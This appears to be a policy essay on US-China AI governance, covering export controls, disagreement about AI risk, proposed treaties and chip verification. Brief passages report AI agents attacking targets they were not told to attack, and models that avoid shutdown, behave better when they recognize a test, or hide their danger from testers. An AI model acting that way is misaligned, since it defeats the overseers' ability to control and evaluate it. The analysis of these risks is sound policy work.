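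The United States already bans sales of its most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could rent the same chips in other countries. On November 16, the Commerce Department tried to close this gap with an interim final rule (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). According to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), foreign data centers must now identify their end users if they serve companies in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba. Chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also face extra licensing requirements, because the department thinks buyers there are more likely to pass the chips on.

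Amodei thinks such controls would make it safe for the United States to slow down, but to Beijing they can look like an attempt to keep China weak. The political scientist John Herz named this problem the "security dilemma" in 1950. When one state protects itself in a way that makes another less safe, the other responds, and both can end up worse off even if neither wanted a conflict. Robert Jervis added in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI meets the second condition, since a model that finds flaws for engineers to fix can also find them for an attacker, but it is less clear whether AI meets the first.

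China's public reaction to Amodei's September essay fits this description. The foreign ministry warned against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook". China has also accused the United States of trying to monopolize the AI industry. China risked nothing by making these statements, and it would have reason to make them even if it felt perfectly safe. Bauschard describes a more dangerous possibility, that Chinese leaders could see a growing American lead as "a closing window". He cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before it succeeded.

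The American and Chinese governments have so far restricted each other while continuing to talk. Trump and Xi met three days after the chip rule came out. Stan (2026), in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*, reports that American officials had said Trump would not raise the scandal over Nvidia, whose chips a Singapore-based company allegedly diverted to China. Trump suggested that his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on that company to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. So the desire for good relations can weaken controls, as well as the other way around. But analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the relationship, and it is easier to keep talking during a chip dispute than to agree on limits. Under such limits, China would have to slow down while the United States worked to widen the gap. Washington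 could address this by offering looser controls in return for restraint it could verify, but Amodei wants to keep the controls in place while the two sides coordinate.

### Disagreement about how dangerous AI is

Joint governance also requires rivals to see the same danger, and even experts disagree about how large it is. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. The median researcher put the chance of human extinction or a similarly severe loss of control at 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) asked AI specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, for the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The specialists' median was 3 percent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 percent. The two groups debated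 for months, with prizes for good arguments, but their estimates barely changed.

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) examined why people disagree about the danger. It brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were skeptical, and asked which events before 2030 would change their minds. At the end, the worried group's median chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20 percent and the skeptics' was 0.12 percent. One of the most useful questions they found was whether an independent evaluator would conclude that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected the answer to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point. The sample was small and the study predates the events of 2026, but it suggests that even dramatic test results may not lead the two groups to agree.

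The two groups were much closer on the broader question of whether AI would severely harm humanity within a thousand years. The skeptics put the chance at 30 percent and the worried group at 40 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed. A government that expects the danger in two centuries has little reason to accept costly limits now.

Some critics reject the idea behind the warnings. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, argues that artificial general intelligence is an illusion that distorts policy and distracts policymakers. He says people imagine a machine with unlimited intelligence, its own goals and the power to impose them, and then design rules for that machine instead of for the computer systems that exist. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) also denies that superintelligence is a useful basis for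 policy. It predicts that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity did, because organizations are slow to adopt new technology.

Events in 2026 have weakened part of this case. OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, as Amodei stresses, so software can evidently pursue harmful aims its developers did not choose. Physical and social obstacles might still keep such software from taking over the world. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about slow adoption is also less reassuring about AI that companies use to build more AI, because only a few companies need to adopt it.

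David Krueger, Critch's co-author on the 2020 survey, now runs Evitable, an organization that aims to end the race to superintelligence. He considers human extinction "more likely than not" on the present course. In their interview, *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, Mattila answered that nobody had shown how it would happen, and that people who want to restrict basic freedoms have to make the case. Krueger replied that nobody knows the exact path. He asked Mattila to picture robots that design, build and pay for more robots, while AI also runs the government and the security forces.

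Uncertainty about how people might lose control of AI makes an agreement to prevent it harder to write, though it doesn't mean the danger is small. Unlike a ban on a named chemical, such a treaty has to specify which activities lead to loss of control, and experts disagree about that.

Governments can cooperate on nearer dangers without settling any of this. Samm Sacks, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told the Associated Press that Trump and Xi needed only to acknowledge that AI poses risks to both countries. That much agreement can support a channel for communicating about incidents and perhaps common tests of AI systems' hacking ability, but not a limit that makes sense only if AI might kill everyone.

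### Money that depends on growth

AI companies have told investors to expect enormous growth. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that before Anthropic went public, it described a possible market of $30 trillion a year, about as much as the whole American economy produces. Karpf thinks a few companies racing for customers and investors' money is "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". Investors who pay for such growth lose money if it arrives late.

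Spending commitments can put as much pressure on a company to grow as investors do. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, and it had promised to spend about $895 billion in future years, mostly on computing and infrastructure, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). Covering those commitments would take about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate. The company therefore has to grow quickly, and a long pause would leave it paying for chips that it could not use as planned.

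A slowdown that applied to everyone might cost the companies less than this suggests. Suppose a model costs $5 billion to train and earns $1 billion a month until a competitor releases a better one. If the competitor takes six months, the company makes a profit of $1 billion. If a common rule stretches that to nine months, the profit is $4 billion. Competition forces companies to replace their products before they have paid for themselves, so a shared delay could raise profits, which is one reason antitrust authorities are suspicious of such agreements. Chip makers and data center builders, however, earn money from every new round of investment and would lose from any limit on it.

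The industry has also spent heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign group backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. It favors a light national framework over a variety of state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want safeguards. The industry's poor record in the midterms suggests that political spending has less effect when voters are already paying attention. It may have more effect in 2027, when Congress works on definitions and thresholds that few voters will read about, since bank lobbyists did well in similar conditions.

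### Trump and the objection to global rules

In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on November 19, he opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he said the technology had harmful elements that needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) contrasts this with Xi's call at the same meeting for the two countries to prevent AI security risks together.

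Trump's two remarks are compatible, because Washington can loosen a national guardrail whenever it likes, but other countries could hold it to a global rule. Like a national guardrail, the White House Accord can't be enforced by foreigners, since it consists of promises that American companies made to their own government.

The US objection to ceding sovereignty predates Trump and would probably outlast him. The Constitution requires two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty, so 34 senators can block one. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning all nuclear tests, although the United States had stopped testing seven years earlier and the ban would have held its rivals to the same rule. China also guards its sovereignty. Xi can easily support shared rules in general, but that support would be harder to maintain if the rules required inspections of Chinese data centers.

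The United States has let in foreign inspectors when it thought the bargain was worth it. The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 by 74 to 26, and international inspectors now visit American chemical plants. But Congress also passed a law that lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. An AI agreement would probably need a similar exception to pass, and every exception would give the other side reason to worry.

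### Who would be left behind, and who would be in charge

A limit that applies to every country can still preserve existing inequalities. If nobody may train a model above a certain size, the countries that already have such models keep them and the others can't build their own. India objected to the same kind of inequality in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while the rest gave up the right to build any. It refused to sign and went on to build its own weapons.

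Under the November chip rule, developers in Brazil and Indonesia now face more paperwork than developers in many other countries because someone might divert the chips to China, even though the United States didn't accuse either country of threatening anyone. Latecomer governments that have watched this happen may suspect that a global safety rule would work the same way. China can offer them an alternative. Leavy reports that people downloaded the Chinese open model Qwen three billion times in six months, and that developing countries are quickly coming to rely on Chinese AI. Rules that restricted open models would badly hurt these users, who often can't afford the alternatives.

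The Montreal Protocol, the treaty protecting the ozone layer, shows how to deal with this objection. It gave developing countries ten extra years to phase out the harmful chemicals, and in 1990 richer countries agreed to a fund to help pay for replacements. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. An AI agreement could similarly offer latecomers cheap access to tested models and help with securing their computers. Offering extra time would be harder, because a dangerous model built during the grace period could harm everyone.

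People who would not be left behind also worry about joint control. Krueger thinks the most robust way to stop the race is to stop making advanced AI chips. Mattila objects that enforcing such limits would give governments extraordinary power over information and private companies, and would benefit the firms with the best political connections. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argue that keeping powerful AI in a few hands would create a small number of targets, so one failure or one abusive owner could do much more damage. Karpf, by contrast, worries about leaving control to industry, and would not trust Amodei or any other chief executive to set the pace.

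The AI race also concentrates power. Krueger points out that if AI does most of the work, the people who own AI companies could end up with all the power while everyone else depends on them. Since both joint governance and the race concentrate power, it matters how easily the public can remove whoever is in charge. Voters can dismiss a government that abuses a narrow licensing power, and courts can limit it. Voters and courts would have no such control over the winner of a race, and very little over an international body that controlled the world's chips. This argument favors modest joint rules, with national governments enforcing them, over a single world authority.

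### Treaties that take years

AI advances faster than states negotiate treaties. In June Amodei compared politics to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He wrote that four years earlier AI models could hardly produce one sensible line of code, and that they now did most of the programming at the biggest AI companies.

| Treaty | Formal negotiations began | Signing began | Took effect |
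|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol on ozone | 1986 | 1987 | 1989 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1980 | 1993 | 1997 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 1994 | 1996 | Not yet |

Even the fastest of these took more than two years, and a treaty on AI could be out of date before it took effect. The European Union had a similar problem with its AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in April 2021, when few people had heard of chatbots based on large models. ChatGPT appeared while lawmakers were still negotiating, and they had to add rules for general-purpose models.

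Negotiators spent most of those years disagreeing rather than drafting. In July 1963 American, British and Soviet negotiators agreed on the partial nuclear test ban in less than two weeks, after years of failed talks had shown them what each side could accept. Governments can also write treaties that are easy to update. Members of the Montreal Protocol can tighten limits on chemicals it already covers without asking every parliament to ratify the change. An AI treaty could fix its aims and let a technical body revise the tests and thresholds each year, but governments would then have to accept rules they had not yet seen, which strengthens the sovereignty objection.

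### What happens to these forces as the danger grows

Greater danger does not necessarily make rivals more willing to hold back, because the progress that increases the danger usually also makes winning more valuable. In the simple model of a race, restraint becomes more attractive only if the expected harm from racing grows faster than the prize. If both double, each side has the same reason to race as before.

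Disagreement about how dangerous AI is will be the force most likely to weaken as the risks grow, but people respond to evidence of danger, and that evidence may not keep pace with the danger. Amodei told ChinaTalk in an earlier interview that without very strong evidence, the United States and China had good economic and military reasons to keep developing AI. An accident that both governments could examine might provide such evidence, but they would not get it from a model that hid its growing danger from testers.

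Commercial pressure against joint governance will probably grow as AI earns more, until a disaster frightens customers and insurers. The security dilemma could also get worse. As AI comes closer to being a decisive weapon, each side will have more to fear from the other's laboratories and will be less willing to open its own. But the fear of losing control of AI gives each government a reason to want its rival to be careful too.

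While AI seems mostly useful, poorer countries have reason to oppose limits that would keep them from catching up. If it comes to seem mostly dangerous, they could become the strongest supporters of limits on the leaders in AI, because they would share the harm from a race they had no chance of winning.

AI development will almost certainly outpace negotiation by more over time. If AI systems keep taking over the work of building their successors, the technology will change far more during a two-year negotiation around 2028 than it did during one around 2024. Governments that wait for evidence strong enough to end the disagreement may get it when they no longer have time to negotiate.

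## Which agreements are proposed and how they could be checked

Governments that want an AI agreement before the next crisis can start from existing proposals, which range from a ban on one kind of weapon to a possibly decades-long halt to most AI progress. The table lists them roughly from least to most demanding.

| Proposal | What the parties give up | What they gain | What someone has to check |
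|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on narrow, plainly dangerous uses | Uses such as designing biological weapons with AI | Less danger from weapons that could reach their own people | Weapons research and what models help people do |
| Common testing before release | Some time and some secrecy | Warning of dangerous foreign models | That companies test every model and release the version they tested |
| Speed limit on recursive self-improvement | The fastest way to build better models | Time to study each model before it helps build the next | What companies do with their models internally |
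| Chips for Peace | Freedom to leave AI unregulated or sell chips to anyone | Chips and a share of AI's benefits | Members' enforcement and where chips go |
| Draft treaty to forestall superintelligence | More capable general AI, possibly for decades | Protection from a superintelligence nobody can control | Nearly all advanced chips and some research |

### Amodei's three levels

The first three rows are levels of agreement with authoritarian governments that Amodei described in his September essay. On September 23, he asked the UN Security Council to back a ban on AI bioweapons, an example of the lightest level (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dario Amodei asks UN Security Council to back a ban*).

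*Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, a paper from the Washington research institute CEPA, describes a political commitment that states could make not to use AI in research on advanced biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already bans biological weapons however people design them, so the commitment would mostly draw attention to one way of breaking the convention. CEPA thinks the leaders of China, Russia and the United States are unlikely to support it at present.

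Nobody could reliably check compliance with such a ban. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons program for years after joining. A scientist who asks a model about a virus may be working on a vaccine rather than a weapon. The ban might hold anyway if governments see little to gain from cheating. As CEPA points out, AI makes it easier to design sophisticated weapons, but using them remains difficult and unattractive. The ban would not bind terrorists, though, so governments would also have to make sure that models refuse to help them.

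The second level, common testing, could do that. It could start from the tests in Amodei's plan for American law, which include one for biological weapons. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he cites Anthropic's own Claude Mythos Preview, a model that disrupted cybersecurity worldwide, as evidence that disclosure rules are no longer enough.

Testers can confirm that a company releases the same model it submitted by comparing digital fingerprints of the two files. The fingerprints differ if even one number in the model has changed. The American and British institutes already test Chinese open models. Closed models are harder to test because the company has to let in testers whom a rival government trusts. Shared tests would also miss models that a company uses only internally and models that behave better when they recognize a test.

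The third level, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, would restrict work inside the companies. It might be the 60- to 90-day waiting period that Amodei proposes for American companies. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a small trial of this idea. Both countries would keep and continue improving their models, but neither could suddenly get far ahead by letting AI build better AI without pause.

Amodei compares this kind of agreement to Cold War caps on missiles. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT I, which froze the number of their launchers for long-range missiles. Neither country had to disarm, and neither had to trust the other, because satellites could count the fixed silos. Rivals can therefore limit a competition without ending it. But satellites could not detect a company using a model to write training code, because that leaves nothing for them to photograph.

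SALT I limited launchers but not warheads. Both sides put several warheads on each missile, and their arsenals kept growing. Limits on AI chips have a similar weakness, since better algorithms get more out of each chip. The papers Perry World House collected on the AGI race conclude that traditional arms control is a poor fit for AGI. They propose alternatives such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military uses from civilian ones.

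### Chips for Peace and the problem of clubs

The legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe modeled "Chips for Peace" (2024) on Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's 1953 nuclear proposal. According to Hatz's summary, members would commit to regulating frontier AI at home, sharing its benefits broadly, and jointly restricting the supply of chips and other essential inputs to countries that stay out.

This is a market access condition in reverse, because the club controls what outsiders can buy instead of where they can sell. It works as long as members make nearly all the good chips, and China is trying hard to make its own. Hatz also reports the objection that a club of advanced countries could deepen inequality between states, as critics say the nuclear rules have done. Whether that objection holds depends on the second commitment, because if members restricted chips but shared little, outsiders would see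 the club as only an export control.

Amodei wants democracies to coordinate among themselves as well as with China. Toda Peace Institute's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* also objects to his approach, arguing that if the risks are as large as he believes, governance must extend beyond one coalition. It proposes a UN General Assembly process on verification and a central role in setting standards for the countries most exposed to biological and cyber risks. A body with wider legitimacy than any single coalition would certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This would be fairer, but the United States would be very unlikely to accept a body that could restrict American models, since it voted against a UN scientific panel that can't even make recommendations.

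### A treaty to forestall superintelligence

The most detailed proposal for a halt comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues in late 2025, contains a full draft treaty with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition that admitted as many countries as possible. An executive council would run the coalition, and the two countries would be its only members at first.

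The treaty would sort training runs by the number of calculations they use:

- Above 10²⁴, nobody could train a model at all.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², developers could do as they liked.

The upper limit is strict enough to rule out training a model like DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025 that took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. People could keep using existing models, and the draft makes exceptions for specialized systems such as self-driving cars. But nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, widely used Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. The treaty would also ban research that leads toward superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify.

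Scher and colleagues argue that an agreement needs more countries than the United States and China. They estimate that if the United States alone stopped frontier AI development, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, someone else would probably reach the frontier within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore use export controls and sanctions to press holdouts to join, and its members could take stronger measures to disrupt a project aimed at superintelligence.

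The halt would last until researchers had, for example, a several-year record of solving alignment problems and broad agreement that their methods worked. The draft acknowledges that this means giving up useful AI, ending the American lead, risking leaks of secrets through inspections and hurting investors, but considers even a 10 percent chance of extinction worse than all of that. It also acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will, and suggests beginning with transparency and confidence-building measures. The incident channel between Washington and Beijing could count as one.

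One of the draft treaty's assumptions may be out of date. The draft mainly controls training because Scher and colleagues hoped governments would stop development before anyone had built a model that could do much of the work of AI research. If such a model existed, they wrote, governments would also have to control how people use it, which would require more intrusive checks. Less than a year later, Amodei named AI's growing ability to build its successors as the main reason for faster progress, so a treaty signed now would probably need to control use too.

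### Whether a domestic slowdown is enough

The AI Futures Project calls its preferred international slowdown deal Plan A, and Lifland treats the draft treaty, which he calls Plan S, as another acceptable version. Under a deal of this kind, both countries would give up years of faster progress to gain time for safety research. They would have to check what goes on inside laboratories as well as what companies release. Lifland thinks only such a deal can make the risk very small, and he reads Amodei's November essay as implying that a domestic slowdown could probably do it. He concedes that Amodei never says so outright. They differ on four points:

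1. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and that an extra year or two of research could help greatly. Lifland thinks it will take many years to learn how to align superintelligence with high confidence, even if AI speeds up the research.
2. Both accept that the American lead over China limits how long the United States can slow down alone. Lifland concludes that it can't slow down for long enough, while Amodei hopes to protect the lead with export controls.
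3. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Lifland wants to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious.
4. If talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing, and try to slow China down. He calls this Plan B. It resembles what Amodei recommends now, except that Amodei wants to seek an agreement at the same time.

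The disagreement about time matters most. Amodei's own numbers count against a purely domestic slowdown, because a year or two is longer than an American lead of six to eight months. Export controls would have to double that lead, or China would have to slow down too. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes a similar conclusion from Anthropic, that a "meaningful slowdown or pause" would need well-resourced laboratories in several countries to agree.

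The pause in Lifland's plan is a convincing signal because the United States gives up so much by pausing, but it also uses up the US lead while diplomats talk. China could gain by prolonging the talks, and after seven or eight months the United States might have no lead left for Plan B. The plan therefore requires a quick decision about whether China is negotiating in good faith, which is hard to judge from outside.

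In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) doubts that a good example would persuade Beijing. He argues that China will not accept an agreement that keeps it permanently in second place, so the United States must be ready to threaten "trade throttling" to get a mutual one. American and British regulators used a similar threat to bring Japan into the bank capital rules. Unlike Japan, however, China can make a comparable threat in return. It restricted exports of rare earth metals in 2025, and the shortage soon affected American factories.

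Lifland and Amodei also disagree about what a slowdown should limit. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers rules based on assessed risk, such as limiting a company to a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month, or about 11 percent per year. The project says that such a rule, done well, would be ideal because it would reward a company for choosing a safer algorithm even if it were ten times less efficient. But risk assessments are subjective, and two rival governments would probably never agree on whether a laboratory's monthly risk was 0.5 or 2 percent. They could agree on how many chips it had, which favors the limits on computing power that Lifland prefers, at least in a treaty.

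### Deterrence in place of agreement

Some strategists think rivals could restrain each other without signing anything. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state came close to dominating the others through superintelligence, its rivals could sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing its data centers. Each state would hold back because it knew this, without having to give up anything in advance or rely on its rivals' goodwill.

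The main objection to deterrence is that a state cannot reliably tell when a rival is close to superintelligence, as the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). A nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, but a laboratory close to superintelligence may look like one that is training another chatbot. A government that waits for proof may attack too late, while one that acts on suspicion may start a war over a false alarm. If the decisive step is a better algorithm, the rival can also run it somewhere else after losing a data center.

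Hatz's review includes an earlier suggestion, made by Baum and colleagues in 2022, that rival AI powers could coexist fairly peacefully if each could credibly threaten to retaliate for attacks on its essential AI infrastructure. Such a threat would also discourage the sabotage that Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on.

Deterrence therefore still requires verification. A state would need to know as much about its rival's chips and research as under a treaty, but would have to find out by spying. The fear of sabotage may be more useful as a reason to negotiate. The draft treaty keeps disruption as a last resort against a state that ignores sanctions.

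### What each method of checking can find

josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, divides verification into unilateral and bilateral methods. A government can use satellites and spies without the other side's help, but it needs cooperation to inspect a building or read a company's records.

| Method | What it can detect | What it misses | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
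| Counting chips | Large purchases and missing shipments | Smuggled chips and factories outside the system | Sales records exist, but no complete count |
| Locating chips | A chip in the wrong country | What the chip is doing | Optional software exists |
| Monitoring data centers | Large sites and heavy power use | Small sites and the purpose of the work | Satellites can do this now |
| Confirming what a computation was for | Training that someone passes off as ordinary use | Anything on undeclared chips | Parts work in experiments, but none is secure against a hostile state |
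| Inspections | Hidden equipment and false records | Sites nobody suspects | A few American companies admit evaluators, but no treaty sends inspectors |
| Protected whistleblowers | Secret projects and intentions | Projects with few or frightened staff | Some laws protect them, but no international system does |

Counting chips is practical because their supply is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Inspectors could record each chip as it leaves the factory and follow it to its buyer. Chips already in circulation are harder to count. Scher and colleagues propose looking for them through sales records, compulsory reports, intelligence, power data and surprise inspections. They doubt that voluntary reports would be enough, because each side would assume that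 the other was hiding chips. Smuggled chips are poorly counted. In 2025 the Center for a New American Security, a research institute, estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China the year before.

A trusted computer can locate a chip by sending it a message and timing the reply. If a signed reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 kilometers away, because no signal travels faster than light. Nvidia announced optional software for this in December 2025. An owner can leave the software switched off, which is suspicious but not proof of a violation.

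Satellites work well for detecting the largest projects. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations would keep about 100,000 H100s busy for a month, at a realistic speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second each. The chips would draw roughly 140 megawatts, and a site that size needs power lines and cooling equipment that are visible in satellite images. But a run of 10²⁴, the draft treaty's upper limit, would take only 1,000 chips for the same month. Those would draw about 1.4 megawatts and fit in an ordinary commercial building, so a government checking compliance with a stricter limit depends more on the other side's cooperation.

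Confirming what a computation was for is the least developed method. Training usually keeps thousands of chips exchanging data in step, while running a finished model for customers involves many separate jobs. Inspectors can therefore look for clues in power use and network traffic, though a company could try to disguise them. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) proposes a stronger check. Chips regularly save fingerprints of the model as it trains, and inspectors later rerun parts of the training to see whether they get the same results. If 1 percent of the recorded steps were false and inspectors reran 300 at random, they would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false step. This works only for chips the inspectors know about, and they need either access to valuable code and data or a secure way to rerun the training without seeing them.

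Chips could also report which software they run. Some Nvidia chips can already do this to protect customers' data, but their designers did not expect the owner to be a government with the time and laboratory to tamper with them. In October 2025, researchers defeated protections of this kind with less than $1,000 of equipment. Scher and colleagues therefore want inspectors to have continuing physical access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant hardware.

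Nuclear inspections provide a model for visits to declared sites. For suspicious sites, the model is the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" on short notice. No member did so in the convention's first 25 years, probably because accusing another government is diplomatically risky and finding nothing is embarrassing. An AI treaty could make surprise visits routine, so that a visit would not amount to an accusation. The evaluators now inside Anthropic and OpenAI are the closest equivalent to resident inspectors. Amodei considers them the key to verifying any promise about pace, because they can examine the training process as well as the finished model. But the companies chose them, so China would not rely on them, just as Washington would not rely on evaluators chosen by DeepSeek.

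Whistleblowers can reveal things that no sensor records, such as a plan to cheat, but they need protection. In 1986 the technician Mordechai Vanunu told a British newspaper about Israel's secret nuclear weapons. Israeli agents abducted him, and he spent 18 years in prison. California's 2025 law on frontier AI protects some employees who report catastrophic risks, but no American law can protect an engineer in Shanghai. A treaty could offer whistleblowers asylum and a safe way to contact inspectors.

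Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the research they want to ban, few enough to interview. Whistleblowing works better when more people know a secret. If 200 people work on a hidden project and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is 87 percent. With 20 people, it is 18 percent. As AI agents take over more of the research, secret projects will need fewer people, so whistleblowing will become less effective while the danger grows.

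### One training run, from declaration to suspected breach

Suppose the draft treaty is in force and a Chinese company wants to train a medical model with 5 × 10²³ calculations. That is within the range that requires approval. The company declares the site, the training method and a schedule of 29 days on 500 chips equivalent to H100s. Inspectors compare the chips' serial numbers with a register and check that the method is on an approved list. An unfamiliar method would suggest that someone had done banned research.

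The chips save their fingerprints as planned during training. But when inspectors later read the electricity meter, they find that all 500 chips ran near full power for 70 days. That is enough for about 1.2 × 10²⁴ calculations, which is over the limit.

The company says it finished training on time and spent the other 41 days running the model for hospitals. If so, the network records should show thousands of short jobs, and inspectors can check with the hospitals. If the records show the chips working in step, the company was probably still training. If the company says a fault erased the records, the inspectors know only that something may be wrong.

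They ask to interview the engineers and search the site. Meanwhile, American intelligence agencies look for their own evidence, which the draft explicitly allows. The case then goes to the executive council, where China has one of the two original seats. China might punish the company to save the treaty, or it might defend the company and accuse the United States of spying. The draft gives the United States sanctions and other means of pressure, but it provides no neutral judge to settle a dispute between the two countries.

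By then the company could have copied a forbidden model to a few storage drives. Punishment might discourage the next violation, but it wouldn't erase the copies. Inspectors who checked the meter every day would have had reason to question the company on day 30, before the run crossed the limit on day 58. For AI, frequent checks of modest quality may be more useful than a thorough investigation a year later.

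### How better algorithms erode the limits

A limit on calculations only indirectly limits what a model can do. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10²⁴ calculations to train today would take about 3 × 10²³ next year and 4 × 10²¹ in five years. It would drop below the draft treaty's lower threshold after a little over four years, and anyone could then train it without asking permission. In five years, training it in a month would take about four chips instead of today's 1,000, well under the 16 that anyone may keep at home.

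Progress is also uneven. According to the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing power required by a factor of about seven all at once. Inspectors can plan for steady progress by lowering the threshold each year, but a sudden jump could make the limit useless before they heard of it. If using AI to do AI research raised the rate of improvement from threefold to tenfold a year, the four years would become two.

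Developers can also avoid large training runs. They can improve a strong open model with a little more training, train a small model on a larger one's answers, or let a model use more computation on each question. A cheater could also divide a large run among several small sites, though slow connections between them would make it less efficient. A treaty limit can apply to all the training behind a model, including that of the earlier models it was built from, but inspectors would have to know the model's history.

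Lowering the threshold each year would eventually require inspecting ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues reject that as morally undesirable and perhaps impossible, so they would restrict the research that makes training more efficient. They regret this and want to keep the ban narrow. It would still be harder to enforce than a limit on chips, because ideas have no physical form to track and an improvement that lets a hospital run a model cheaply may also let someone else train a forbidden one. The ban would also have to cover research by AI agents. Inspectors can't interview agents as they would human scientists, so they would have to read the agents' records, if the company had kept them.
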